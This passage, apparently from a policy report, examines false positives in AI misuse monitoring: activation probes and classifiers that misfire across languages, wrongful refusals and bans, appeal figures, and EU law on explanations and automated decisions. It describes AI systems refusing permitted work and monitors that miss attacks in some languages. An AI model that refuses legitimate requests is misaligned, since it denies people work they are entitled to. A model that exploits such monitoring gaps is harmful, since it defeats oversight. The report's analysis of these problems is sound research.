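Translation quality does not seem to explain this, because it was similar in Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese, and the probe did much worse only in Telugu. The study does not report false positive rates, but the probe's AUROC in Amharic was near 0.5, so any threshold that catches most harmful requests in that language must also flag most of the harmless ones that resemble them. A company might avoid the problem by training its probe on many languages, but it could find out only by testing the probe with hard negatives in each language.

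Text filters have similar problems. A commercial text-safety service tested in *SITO* (2026) wrongly flagged 4.3% of harmless Ukrainian text and 1.3% of harmless English text. The margins of error overlap, so the difference may be due to chance. In *Not Safe for All* (2026), one text filter for an image generator blocked harmless prompts 28 percentage points more often when they were in Chicano English, but the gap was close to zero for Indian English.

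This problem has been documented longest in hate-speech detection. In *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) cite research finding that models were up to twice as likely to label tweets offensive if they were written in African American English. They also tested five open systems in eleven languages and found that most were worse than native speakers at telling harmful messages from similar harmless ones.

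They also found that a low false positive rate can be misleading. A system that understands little of a language may rarely flag anything in it, so speakers of that language seem to be treated well even though the system gives them little protection. A company that monitors for misuse should therefore publish missed attacks alongside false positives for each language, because the monitor could otherwise look fairest in the languages where it works worst.

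Fiction writers and people in distress also have to use alarming words for innocent reasons. A novelist may need to describe a poisoning convincingly, and someone frightened about an overdose has to name the drug. None of the studies above measured wrongful flags for either group. Google's 0.7% figure can't be used to estimate how often they are wrongly flagged, because the ordinary prompts in its test were all about coding.

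### Who pays for an error

When a company wrongly refuses an answer, the user usually loses a little time. The harm is greater when the model is working as an agent, because one refusal can stop a long task. Campbell and colleagues point out that a person can rephrase a question, while an automated security agent may fail without anyone noticing and leave a system exposed. That also puts the people whose data the system holds at risk, even though they never used the chatbot.

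Switching a flagged request to a weaker model can also harm people other than the user. A security worker may miss a flaw that the better model would have found, and this may harm the employer or its customers. A user who applies for trusted access to avoid repeated switches has to give up some privacy to correct the company's mistake.

A wrongful ban or police report harms a user far more than a wrongful refusal, but the company's losses do not rise as steeply. It loses one customer through a wrongful ban and may lose almost nothing through a wrongful report. Its commercial interest in avoiding errors therefore protects users least against the most harmful ones.

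A company's interest in avoiding false positives is strongest for ordinary prompts, because blocking too many of them would annoy most of its customers. Security workers and biologists are fewer, so a company can block more of their requests before it notices a loss. Google's weights follow the same pattern, although its stated reason is that attacks are rare.

Lowering the threshold mainly benefits potential victims of attacks, who are numerous but can't be identified. The company also benefits, because a missed attack may bring lawsuits and bad publicity, while most wrongly refused users just try something else. Attackers lose little, since they can go elsewhere. Security workers and vaccine researchers lose more, and because their work protects the same potential victims, refusing them offsets some of the benefit to the public.

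A company can reduce these harms by using different thresholds for different actions. At a precision of 1.3%, a flag is enough to justify a second automated check, which delays the user briefly at most. If the company banned people on the same evidence, about 77 innocent users would lose their accounts for every attacker it removed, assuming each flag came from a different user.

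## What reasons and appeals a blocked or banned user gets

Anthropic and OpenAI both let banned users appeal, but their guidance on appeals doesn't cover individual refused answers. Anthropic (2026) reports that it banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026 and reversed 42,000 bans on appeal. OpenAI admitted in June that it had suspended some accounts by mistake. European Union law requires some online services to give reasons for a ban and forbids some of them from deciding complaints by software alone. Lawyers disagree about how far these duties apply to private chats. In the United States, a banned user relies mostly on the company's terms.

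### After a refusal, a warning or a ban

A ChatGPT user who thinks a refusal was a mistake can rephrase the question or sometimes retry it on a weaker model. Users in some professions can also apply for wider access.

A warning comes with more explanation. OpenAI's *Why Did I Receive a Warning About My Account?* lists three common causes: harmful content, attempts to get round safety filters, and misuse such as spam or phishing. Users keep their access after a warning, but can lose their account for further violations. They can appeal through a link in the warning email.

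Anthropic also warns users whose prompts it believes break its rules, and they can dispute the warning by email. For customers who connect their own software to Claude, the warning depends on the level of violations across the whole account. A small business could therefore get a warning because of what a few of its own customers typed.

The two companies' guidance on bans compares as follows:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
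|---|---|---|
| Grounds for a ban | Repeated policy violations, breaches of the terms, opening an account from an unsupported location | Breaches of policies or terms, ignored warnings, suspected break-ins, failure to complete an identity check |
| How to appeal | A form that appears after logging in to the banned account | A link in the notification email, or a web form |
| Who reviews the appeal | The company's Safeguards team | "Our team" |
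| Access to data | Users can export it, though the company may restrict this depending on the violation | Not mentioned |
| Refunds | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

OpenAI's list of common violations includes sexual content, scams and harassment, but not cybersecurity or biology, two of the subjects for which the company has documented activation classifiers. Neither company promises to tell a banned user which conversation led to the ban or whether an automated monitor flagged it.

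In an unverified complaint on OpenAI's user forum, *Cyber Abuse deactivation appears to be a classifier false positive*, a user called tanwe reports losing an account for "Cyber Abuse". The user, who recruits security staff, had pasted in candidates' résumés containing phrases such as "exploit development". The recruiter guessed that the résumés had caused the ban and offered to supply job postings and the original prompts. OpenAI rejected the appeal with what looked like a standard message and refused to consider another. After the post, a member of staff moved the case to a private support ticket.

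If the recruiter's guess was wrong, the job postings were useless as evidence. A user who knows only the category of the offence has to defend every conversation that might fit it.

In its report for 2024 under EU rules, OpenAI said an automated system tracked each account's violations, sent warnings and could end access after repeated misuse. It said the violations that could lead to a ban were "typically a result of manual review", and a person handled appeals. But OpenAI introduced activation classifiers after the period the report covers, and it now promises manual review only in some cases.

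People usually sign in to Gemini with a general Google account. If Google disables that account, the owner can appeal, but may lose access to email, photos and documents as well as Gemini until the appeal succeeds. A mistaken ban on a whole Google account can therefore do much more harm than a mistaken ban from a service that offers only a chatbot.

### Anthropic's appeal figures

Anthropic has published the number of bans, appeals and reversals for four half-years. The percentages below are calculated from its rounded totals:

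| Period | Bans | Appeals | Reversals | Appeals per ban | Reversals per appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3% | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1% | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6% | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5% | 10.6% |

These figures don't show what share of Anthropic's bans are wrong, because they don't show how many users who did not appeal were wrongly banned. The error rate therefore can't be read from the last column, which is about a tenth, or calculated by dividing reversals by bans, which gives 0.37%.

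The same published appeal figures can fit very different error rates. Suppose a company bans 10,000 accounts, receives 350 appeals and reverses 37 bans, which matches Anthropic's latest rates. Its real error rate could be 0.4%, if it wrongly banned only 40 people and nearly all of them appealed and won, or 20%, if it wrongly banned 2,000 and most of them never appealed.

Banned users have many reasons not to appeal. Some miss the email, and others open an account with a competitor. Someone who runs hundreds of fake accounts may abandon them all. Reviewers make mistakes, so a rejected appeal does not prove that the ban was right.

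The totals also mix very different offences. Anthropic (2025) described the bans in late 2024 only as violations of its usage policy, and the company described those in early 2025 the same way. By January 2026, Anthropic (2026) also mentioned breaches of its terms of service and its rules on supported regions, so part of the later increase could come from a wider count. A person banned for logging in from an unsupported country may win an appeal by proving where they live, but that result doesn't measure how well the company detects misuse.

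In early 2026, bans and appeals both rose nearly eightfold from the previous half-year, while reversals rose about 25-fold. Anthropic does not give a reason. It may have made more mistakes, or its reviewers may have become more willing to correct them. A single faulty detection rule could also have produced thousands of identical reversals.

Anthropic does not separate bans that began with automated detection from other bans, although the Santa Clara Principles recommend doing so. Nobody outside the company can tell how many of the 42,000 reversals involved a classifier, let alone an activation probe.

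The number of appeals also affects how carefully reviewers can read them. Reviewing 398,000 appeals in six months, at half an hour each, would take about 200 full-time reviewers. Anthropic does not publish how many reviewers it has or how long a decision takes. On its appeals page, it warns that replies are slower than normal because of a recent launch and an increase in email.

### OpenAI's mistaken suspensions in June 2026

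On June 5, 2026, OpenAI mistakenly suspended an undisclosed number of accounts. In its closing message, the company said that "incorrectly suspended users" had regained access and received an email. Pulsetic's *Some users may experience issues accessing OpenAI accounts* (2026), a log kept by a site that tracks service failures, records the message. In an undated notice that appears to concern the same incident, OpenAI blamed "an issue" and said it was still working through the effects on subscriptions and credits.

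OpenAI did not explain what the issue was, so there is no evidence that activation classifiers were involved. Its duration is also uncertain, since Pulsetic recorded less than three hours and Pingoru's *Some users may experience issues accessing OpenAI accounts* (2026) recorded nearly 17. Both classed the incident as minor, though it could have been serious for a user with a deadline that day.

Some users posted on OpenAI's forum that they were still locked out after the company declared the problem solved. In the thread *Account Deactivated*, a user named rvarella asked why appeals were failing. OpenAI's support staff confirmed that a known issue had wrongly deactivated some accounts and told anyone still affected to open a support ticket. In another thread, *Banned for no reason, terrible support*, staff sympathised with a user whose appeal OpenAI might have processed "before the broader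 fix was rolled out". They called the incident a "mass suspension event" and dated it to July 5, apparently meaning June 5.

That reply suggests a weakness in appeals during a system failure. A reviewer who does not know that the software is faulty may assume the suspension was justified. OpenAI has not confirmed that its reviewers rejected valid appeals for this reason. A company could guard against the problem by automatically reopening every appeal it rejected while a fault was active.

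More complaints followed around June 25. OpenAI acknowledged in one notice that its systems for preventing abuse and fraud had wrongly limited some accounts' use of Codex. OpenAI's *Small Number of Users Have Incorrectly Cancelled Subscription* (2026) covered wrongly cancelled subscriptions. Several users also reported mistaken bans, which neither notice mentioned.

These users' complaints are unverified, and some of the writers may have broken the rules. In *Pro account incorrectly deactivated in the June 25 incident*, a user says they discovered the ban only when they tried to log in, then received a standard rejection five days later. A user in *Pro 20x Account Deactivated Due to Potential Guardrail False Positives* got the account back with an apology, but without the paid subscription. A similar unverified complaint dates from the June 5 incident. In *Account Suspension Appeal*, Kanon0917,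 a computer vision student, reports losing access to outlines and research notes stored in old conversations.

Access to their data would have reduced the harm to that student, even if the appeal took weeks. Letting banned users download their own conversations costs a company little and rarely helps an attacker unless the conversations contain dangerous material. Anthropic allows exports but restricts them for some violations, which is a sensible compromise.

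### Meta's automated appeals

Social media users have had similar disputes for longer. In March 2026 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, announced that AI would handle more account bans and appeals. Months later it laid off thousands of people, including some who had done that work, according to The Next Web's *Meta’s AI is deleting accounts* (2026), citing New York Times reporting.

One of the people affected was Camille Hanson, who runs an English-teaching business from Portugal with her husband. Meta accused her of fraud and deception and flagged accounts with nearly a million followers for deletion. It rejected her appeal a week later and told her she could not ask for another review. More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and have a person review appeals.

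Meta replies that its new tools make 13% fewer mistakes than human staff and catch 10% more violations. It also says its older tools had banned all five accounts that the newspaper raised. If the 13% figure is right, using the new tools for first decisions could spare many innocent people. But Meta has not published the staff error rate behind that comparison. If staff wrongly banned 1,000 people, the new tools would still wrongly ban 870, who would need a way to get the mistake corrected.

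If AI also decides the appeal, a second system trained on similar data may repeat the first one's error. A human reviewer can follow up an explanation that the software was not designed to consider. Athenia Rodney, who runs the community group JuneteenthNY, lost her accounts over alleged child abuse material after hackers took them over. She sent identity documents, complained to a US regulator and contacted Meta employees, but recovered the accounts only after the New York Times intervened.

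Hanson probably lost more than most ChatGPT users would if they were banned, because a chatbot user normally has no audience to lose. The difference is smaller for someone who uses a chatbot for daily work or keeps years of notes in it.

### What the Digital Services Act requires

The EU's Digital Services Act sets out much of what these users were asking for. It covers "intermediary services", which transmit or store information that other people provide. The law, whose text the Council of the European Union has published, places more duties on some services than on others:

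| Article | What the company must do | Which services |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | Explain its restrictions clearly, including its use of algorithms and human review, and enforce them proportionately | All intermediary services |
| 15 | Report at least once a year on its moderation, including the accuracy and possible error rate of automated tools | All intermediary services, with an exception for small companies |
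| 17 | Give users reasons when it restricts their content or suspends their account | Hosting services, which store information at a user's request |
| 20 | Provide a free complaints system, with qualified staff supervising decisions | Online platforms, which also make stored information public |
| 21 | Deal in good faith with an outside dispute body that the user chooses | Online platforms |

If Article 17 applied, OpenAI would have had to send the recruiter a notice stating the facts behind the ban, the rule it relied on and why the material broke that rule. The notice would also have had to say whether automated means had detected the material or helped make the decision. It must be specific enough for the user to appeal effectively, but this does not obviously require a company to reveal a probe's score or threshold, which an attacker might exploit.

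Under Article 20, a user has at least six months to complain. The company must give a reasoned answer and may not decide "solely on the basis of automated means". The rule covers online platforms such as Facebook and Instagram, so Meta would appear to have broken it if software alone rejected Hanson's appeal from Portugal. However, companies can still use software to help decide complaints. A company could argue that it complies if qualified staff supervise an AI reviewer, and the article does not specify how close that supervision must be.

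A user who still disagrees can go to an independent dispute body certified by a national regulator. The body normally has 90 days to decide, or up to 180 in very complex cases. It charges the user little or nothing, and the platform pays the fees if it loses. But the decision is not binding, so the platform can refuse to restore the account even if the user wins. The user can also go to court.

Article 15 addresses the lack of published error rates, but a company can satisfy its wording with very little information. In the accuracy and error section of its 2024 report, OpenAI described a 42% improvement in one of its text and image classifiers on an internal test, using a combined measure of how many violations the classifier caught and how many of its flags were correct. The report does not give the share of banned users who had done nothing wrong, which someone deciding whether to trust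 a ban would want to know.

### Whether a chatbot falls within the Act

Lawmakers wrote these rules mainly for services that carry other people's material, but a chatbot writes its own answers. Whether Article 17 applies to a ban from ChatGPT or Claude depends on whether the service stores information "at the request of" its users.

Lorente and Gardhouse (2026), in *Between search and platform*, argue that ChatGPT is a hosting service because it keeps users' prompts and the customised chatbots, called GPTs, that they create. They also classify search engines as hosting services, reasoning that people who use one implicitly ask it to keep their queries. They acknowledge that scholars have not agreed on this.

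The argument is stronger for saved chats than for search queries, because someone who returns to last month's conversation clearly wants the company to have kept it. A person who asks one question in a temporary chat wants an answer, and any storage is incidental.

Articles 20 and 21 are harder to apply because they cover online platforms, and a service counts as one only if it makes stored information available to the public. Publishing a GPT in OpenAI's store makes information public, but asking privately about bird flu does not. If OpenAI closed a whole account over the private question, lawyers could disagree about whether the right to complain covered the ban, because the same account could also be used to publish GPTs.

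The Act fits refused answers least well. Its duty to give reasons covers restrictions on information the user supplied and suspensions of the service "in whole or in part". A user could argue that a blocked prompt is a partial suspension, but the company could reply that the service remained available and it had only declined to write something.

OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* covers the ordinary ChatGPT interface as well as OpenAI's public features. It says users can challenge "certain moderation decisions" under Article 20 and refers to outside dispute bodies, but it does not specify which decisions qualify. It also counts warnings and suspensions of the service in the same category, so that category does not show how many people lost access.

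Anthropic defines the Act's scope more narrowly, describing only "some aspects" of Claude.ai as within it. The overview of its report does not list these aspects, though Anthropic states there that Claude's safety training and prompt classifiers also apply to parts of the service outside the scope. A person banned over a private conversation could not tell from the overview alone whether Anthropic accepts that the Act applies.

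The European Commission named ChatGPT a "very large online search engine" on August 31, 2026. The category covers services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* puts the average for ChatGPT's search feature at 185.6 million in the six months to September 30. According to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet the category's extra duties, which include assessing and reducing risks to fundamental rights.

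Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* reports that the European Commission called ChatGPT a "hybrid service". It is still unclear how the Digital Services Act treats ordinary conversations. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, point out that most people do not experience ChatGPT as a web search. They see a case for treating the chat function as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess along with those of search, but they expect this to become clear only as the Commission supervises the company.

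The designation is of limited use to a banned user. It requires independent audits and gives approved researchers access to data, which could reveal whether a monitor wrongly blocks certain groups. OpenAI must also publish a short summary of its terms and the available remedies. But only users of online platforms have the right to a supervised complaint and an outside dispute body, and the Commission designated ChatGPT as a search engine. Douek's preferred remedies, audits and oversight of the whole system, therefore have a firmer legal basis than individual appeals.

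Data protection law may give European users a separate right to an explanation of some automated decisions. The Digital Services Act entitles users of any intermediary service to a way to contact the provider that does not rely solely on automation. OpenAI names an AI chat interface as its official contact point for EU users and also gives a telephone number.

### Contract terms and Section 230 in the United States

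No general federal law in the United States gives a banned chatbot user a right to reasons or an appeal. The relationship is based mainly on a contract that the company wrote. OpenAI says users can keep their access only if they follow its terms and policies, and it makes the initial decision about whether they have. A user might sue if the company broke a specific promise, such as a refund, but has little legal basis for demanding an appeal if the contract doesn't promise one.

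Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 law, gives online services a further defence. One part prevents courts from treating a service as the publisher of information someone else provided. Another protects good-faith decisions to restrict material the service considers "otherwise objectionable". Courts have used the law to dismiss claims by people banned from social media. In *Murphy v. Twitter* (2021), for example, a California appeals court rejected a writer's claims that Twitter had broken its contract by banning her.

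How Section 230 applies to chatbots is less clear. A ban based on a user's prompts resembles a social media ban, because the user wrote the material that the company objected to. But when the company refuses to generate an answer, it is withholding its own output. In either case, the company may not need immunity if its contract never promised the user an answer or a permanent account.

In practice, American and European users' options differ most when a company makes a mistake and will not correct it. An American user can ask a regulator or a journalist for help, as Rodney did, or bring a lawsuit that may cost far more than the subscription. A European user of an online platform can also turn to an outside dispute body.

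## What privacy law requires of activation monitoring

A banned user in Europe who falls outside the Digital Services Act may still have rights under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. The GDPR lets companies score conversations if they have a lawful reason, but it restricts bans decided by software alone and can entitle the user to an explanation. No published ruling appears to address an activation probe. The best guides are the EU Court of Justice's judgments on credit scores and on pseudonymised comments from a bank's shareholders.

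Suppose a chemist in Dublin tests river water for pesticides. She asks a chatbot how organophosphates, a common group of insecticides, break down and how they act on nerves. Nerve agents belong to the same chemical family, so a probe gives several of her exchanges high scores, and a text classifier also flags them. After the fourth flag in a month, the company's software closes her paid account. In one of the flagged chats she had mentioned her medicine for a muscle disease, because it blocks the same enzyme as the pesticides.

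### Whether activations and scores are personal data

The GDPR defines personal data as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". The chemist's messages qualify because the company stores them under her account. Her scores qualify too. Under the Court's case law, information relates to a person if its content, purpose or effect links it to them. A score that contributed to the closure of her account affected her, even if it described only a text.

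Data with no name attached is harder to classify. In the CJEU case *EDPS v SRB* (2025), the Single Resolution Board, the EU body that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular, a failed Spanish bank. It passed some of them to the consultancy Deloitte with a code in place of each name. The Court held that a comment expressing someone's opinion relates to that person, but that the coded comments were not necessarily personal data for everyone who held them. They remained personal data for the board, which could match the codes to names, but might not be personal data for Deloitte if it had no realistic way to find out who wrote them.

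That case was about the privacy rules for EU institutions, which define personal data in essentially the same way as the GDPR, according to the full judgment on Lexploria. So if the company replaces the chemist's name with a code but can still link the code to her account, the GDPR still covers her scores. A contractor who received only codes and scores might be in Deloitte's position. The Law Society of Ireland's *CJEU ruling knock-on for subject-access requests* explains that the test for such a recipient is whether the risk of identification is non-existent or insignificant.

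Activations usually exist only for a moment, but the GDPR sets no minimum time for processing. A company that runs a probe on the chemist's question is processing her personal data even if it stores nothing afterwards.

A company might store activations, for example to train new probes. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, give a strong reason not to treat these activations as anonymous, even if the company removes the account details. They proved that if developers set a standard language model's initial weights at random and train it in the usual way, two different prompts have zero probability of producing exactly the same activations at the last token. They also compared about 5 billion pairs of prompts and found no match in any model they tested.

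Their method recovers a prompt one token at a time. It tries different first tokens until the model's activations match the stored ones, keeps that token and moves on to the second. For a prompt of 20 tokens and a vocabulary of 32,000, this takes at most 640,000 attempts (20 × 32,000), whereas testing every possible prompt would take 32,000^20. On the small model GPT-2, the method recovered all 100 test prompts exactly, in an average of 28 seconds each. It also recovered every ten-token prompt in a test on compressed versions of two larger models.

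The method needs access to the model and the activations at every token in one layer. The last token's activations are enough in principle, but Nikolaou and colleagues had no efficient way to recover the text from those alone. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026), a later study of the same problem, similarly says that only one text fits a full set of activations, but that computing it efficiently is difficult.

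Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that companies storing or transmitting activations should have the same data protection duties for them as for prompts. This seems right for complete activations, because someone with the model could use them to recover the chemist's words, including the remark about her illness. That reasoning doesn't extend to a score. A score between 0 and 1, rounded to two decimal places, has only 101 possible values, so many conversations share each one. The score is still personal data because the company can link it to her.

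### The legal basis for scoring

Article 6 of the GDPR lists six grounds for processing personal data. Consent is a poor basis for misuse monitoring because people must be free to refuse it, and attackers would refuse. Legal obligation is also a weak basis, because EU law requires developers of the most capable models to reduce serious risks but doesn't require them to score every user. Companies can instead rely on their "legitimate interests", and an archived version of Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* lists detecting misuse among them.

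The Court's test for this ground has three steps:

1. The company, or someone else, must have a legitimate interest.
2. The processing must be necessary, meaning that no less intrusive measure would protect that interest about as well.
3. The interests and rights of the people whose data the company uses must not override it.

Preventing a chatbot from helping with chemical weapons clearly passes the first step. The second step depends on whether less intrusive monitoring would work. The third depends on what users reasonably expect, how much the processing affects them and what safeguards they have. A score that exists only momentarily, and that the company deletes if it is low, should usually pass.

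The company needs a separate justification for each further use. Storing the chemist's high scores for years, or combining them into a risk rating for her account, affects her more than checking one answer does. The archived policy also allows Anthropic to train safety models on flagged chats. That could reduce future mistakes, but if the company labels her harmless questions as misuse, the next probe could learn to flag other pesticide chemists.

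If the company relies on legitimate interests to process the chemist's data, she can object, and the company must then stop unless it has compelling grounds to continue. She would probably not win an exemption from live monitoring, since attackers could claim the same exemption. She would have a much stronger objection if the company kept a flag it knew to be wrong.

#### Health data and suspected crimes

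A legitimate interest alone does not permit the processing of sensitive data. Article 9 of the GDPR forbids processing data about health, religion, political opinions, sex life and several other subjects unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent or a substantial public interest with a basis in EU or national law.

The chemist's remark about her medicine is health data. In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the Court held that when a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them, the prohibition applies if the collection includes even one sensitive item. On a strict reading, the company could not lawfully score her chat without explicit consent or another exception.

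The company could reply that its probe tests for weapons content and that the score reveals nothing about her illness. This argument is reasonable for the score but less convincing for the activations, which contain the whole message. The Court also said in *Meta* that the prohibition applies whether or not a company intends to obtain sensitive information. But the strict reading would cause the same problem when the model processes her message to answer it, so courts may look for a narrower interpretation to avoid making ordinary chatbots almost impossible to run.

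Under Article 10, a private company can process data about criminal convictions and offences only if EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards. A flag for "possible breach of our chemistry policy" is probably not offence data, because asking how pesticides work is not a crime. A record describing the chemist as a suspected weapon-maker is much more likely to count as offence data.

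Ireland's Data Protection Act 2018 allows companies to process offence data when necessary to prevent injury to another person or damage to property. That could cover a credible threat, but it would hardly justify storing the data for years after a mistaken flag. Reporting the chemist to the police would need a separate justification.

### Whether software alone decided the ban

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The leading case is the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment after the German credit agency involved.

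A lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. SCHUFA argued that it only provided information and that its customers made the decisions. But the German court had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low, so the EU Court held that calculating the score was a decision. If only the bank's refusal had counted as one, SCHUFA would not have owed her an explanation, and the bank could not have explained a score it had not calculated. The ruling depends on the factual finding about how banks used the scores (Verfassungsblog, 2023).

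The chemist's ban clearly counts as a decision. It probably has a legal effect too, because guidelines that EU data protection authorities adopted in 2018 give the cancellation of a contract as an example. The effect of losing a free account is less certain, although someone who loses years of research notes could have a good case. The remaining condition depends on what people at the company did:

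| What the company did | Solely automated? | Does Article 22 apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Software refused one answer | Yes | Usually not, because the effect is small |
| Software closed the account | Yes | Yes, if losing the account is significant |
| An employee approved the ban without reading the chats | In substance, yes | Probably |
| An employee read the chats and could reject the ban | No | Probably not, unless the score still determines the result |

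The closest precedent for the third row is a 2023 ruling by the Amsterdam Court of Appeal. The court held that Article 22 covered Uber's closure of drivers' accounts for suspected fraud, because the human involvement was little more than symbolic. Those drivers lost their income, which is a more serious effect than most chatbot bans have.

The fourth row is less certain because the SCHUFA judgment concerned two separate organisations. An AI company that both calculates the score and closes the account can explain both, so the gap in legal protection that worried the Court is smaller. But the Court defined "decision" broadly. If a reviewer approves every ban above a certain score, a regulator could reasonably treat the score as the decision itself.

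An employee who approves 98 of 100 proposed bans may be careless, or the cascade may be right 98% of the time. The company could find out by adding cases it already knows are harmless. If the employee approves bans in most of those cases too, the review provides very little protection.

#### When an automated ban is allowed

The Court treats Article 22 as a general prohibition, so the company can break it even if the chemist never complains. The prohibition does not apply if the automated decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law with suitable safeguards, or based on explicit consent.

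A company would probably rely on the first and argue that it cannot check every ban by hand. Spending ten minutes on each of Anthropic's 11.4 million bans in the first half of 2026 would take about 1,900 full-time reviewers. But the company could limit human review to bans that depend on what a conversation meant, and leave cases such as mass-produced fake accounts to software. The argument from scale is therefore weak in a case like the chemist's, which depends on why she asked about pesticides.

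The GDPR's introductory text includes an exception for automated decisions that protect the "security and reliability" of a service, but it applies only where EU or national law expressly authorises such decisions. A company can't create this exception in its own terms.

If the company relies on a contract or explicit consent, it must still let the chemist give her side, contest the ban and have a person intervene. Article 22 also forbids basing an automated decision on sensitive data without explicit consent or a substantial public interest recognised in law. This restriction is relevant to the chemist because the text about her medicine's effect on nerves may have contributed to the flag.

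### What explanation the chemist is owed

In the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment had rated her too great a risk. The credit agency, Dun & Bradstreet, later gave her information suggesting that her credit was very good, but refused to tell her more, citing trade secrets.

The Court held that people have a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data in an automated decision. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not satisfy this right, because most people could not understand it. The explanation must be concise and clear, and a company must provide it even when the process is complex. The Court suggested that, for a credit score, it might be enough to tell the customer how much the result would have changed if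 their personal data had been different.

By this standard, a useful explanation to the chemist would identify the four conversations and the rule against helping with chemical weapons. She would also learn that two classifiers had scored her questions as similar to forbidden ones, and that the fourth flag had automatically closed her account. She could then reply that she tests river water and send proof of her job. Giving her the 4,096 weights of a probe would be useless, and telling her only that she had violated the usage policy would be too vague.

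The company could also find out which passages mattered by removing them one at a time and rerunning the probe. But if several passages are each enough to trigger a flag, removing any one of them would leave the flag in place, and the company might wrongly conclude that none of them mattered. It would need to test removing combinations of passages as well.

The explanation must describe how the company made its decision, so the company cannot just have a language model write a plausible reason afterwards. If a company banned the chemist based on a combined score like Anthropic's, an explanation based only on the text classifier's output would leave out how the probe contributed to the decision.

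#### Trade secrets and attackers

The credit agency had relied on an Austrian law that generally denied access to information if disclosure would reveal a trade secret. The Court ruled that the GDPR does not allow such a blanket exclusion. A company that claims a trade secret must show the protected information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person can see.

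This procedure would suit activation monitors. Ireland's Data Protection Commission could examine the chemist's scores, the threshold and the training data without publishing details that might help an attacker, and the chemist could still learn which conversations led to the ban. The judgment dealt with trade secrets and other people's data, so a company that withholds information only for security reasons may need a different legal basis. A company would probably cite trade secrets as well as security.

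The right to this explanation applies to decisions covered by Article 22. If a person at the company really made the decision, the chemist could still ask for a copy of her personal data, which should normally include her flags and scores. The company has one month to respond, or up to three for a complex request. If it refuses, she can complain to the Commission or go to court.

### How long the company can keep flags

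Under the GDPR, companies may keep personal data in identifiable form only for as long as their purpose requires, and they must keep it accurate. The regulation doesn't set a number of years, and the retention periods companies publish vary widely.

Anthropic publishes unusually specific retention periods. It removes deleted consumer chats from its systems within 30 days, according to its page *How long do you store my data?*. If automated systems flag a chat as a policy violation, Anthropic may keep the text for up to two years and the safety scores for up to seven. It gives the same two periods for its commercial products. An older page, *Data input controls and audit*, gave seven years for safety scores on all products without limiting this to flagged chats.

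Google has said it may keep Gemini chats seen by human reviewers for up to three years, even if the user deletes them. OpenAI's general rule has been to remove deleted ChatGPT conversations within 30 days unless it needs them for security or legal reasons, with no fixed limit on how long it can keep them in those cases. A user knows more about how long a chat could be kept under a fixed maximum, even a long one, than under an open-ended exception.

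Under Anthropic's rule, a flag starts the longer retention period even if nobody confirms a violation. Anthropic could therefore keep a harmless chat for two years if the system wrongly flags it. It could keep the score for five more years after deleting the text, when nobody could reread the conversation to check the flag. If the company later used the score against the chemist, she would have very little evidence to challenge it.

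A company has legitimate reasons to keep some records. An attacker may return after a year, and the company may need evidence if a banned customer sues. In Ireland, customers usually have six years to bring a contract claim. But these reasons support keeping the records of a disputed ban more than keeping every score. If the company lifts a ban on appeal, it should also correct or delete the flags so that they don't count against the customer again.

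A second SCHUFA judgment, issued the same day in 2023, supports stricter limits on retention. When people were released from their debts, Germany's public insolvency register deleted their entries after six months, but SCHUFA kept copies for three years. The Court held that SCHUFA could not keep them longer than the register did. No public register sets a limit for misuse flags, but the case shows that the Court will reject a retention period that prevents people from making a fresh start.

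Monitoring can also lead a company to store data that it would otherwise delete. In June 2026, Anthropic began requiring 30-day data retention for its Fable and Mythos models, even for business customers whose arrangements otherwise provide for no storage. If the chemist's laboratory had chosen a no-storage arrangement to protect its clients, it would have to accept the retention or use another model.

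#### Impact assessments

Article 35 of the GDPR requires a company to carry out an impact assessment before it processes personal data in a way that is likely to create a high risk for people. The law's examples include systematic and extensive automated evaluation of people that leads to significant decisions about them, and large-scale processing of sensitive data. A chatbot company that scores every user and uses the scores to support bans should almost certainly carry out an assessment.

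The assessment must describe the processing, test whether it is necessary and proportionate, identify the risks, and set out measures to reduce them. For a misuse probe, the assessment should include false positive rates for groups such as chemists, the number of people each reviewer must assess, and a reason for each retention period. If the risk would remain high despite those measures, the company must consult the data protection authority before the processing starts.

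The company doesn't have to publish the assessment, so the chemist may never learn whether anyone considered people who study pesticides. The Data Protection Commission can demand to see the assessment, which makes a complaint useful even if the company has already restored her account.

### The AI Act's ban on predicting crime

Since February 2025 the EU's AI Act has banned using AI to predict whether a person will commit a crime when the prediction is "based solely on" profiling the person or assessing their personality traits. The ban is mainly aimed at systems that treat people as likely criminals because of facts such as their nationality, debts or the car they drive.

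The ban probably doesn't cover the chemist's probe, which scores what she wrote and does not predict from her personal traits that she will commit a crime. It also exempts systems that help people assess someone's involvement in a crime based on objective, verifiable facts.

The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on banned practices narrow the ban further for private companies. The ban generally doesn't cover a company that profiles customers to protect its own interests if any assessment of criminal risk is incidental. It can apply if the company makes the assessment for the police or because a law requires it to.

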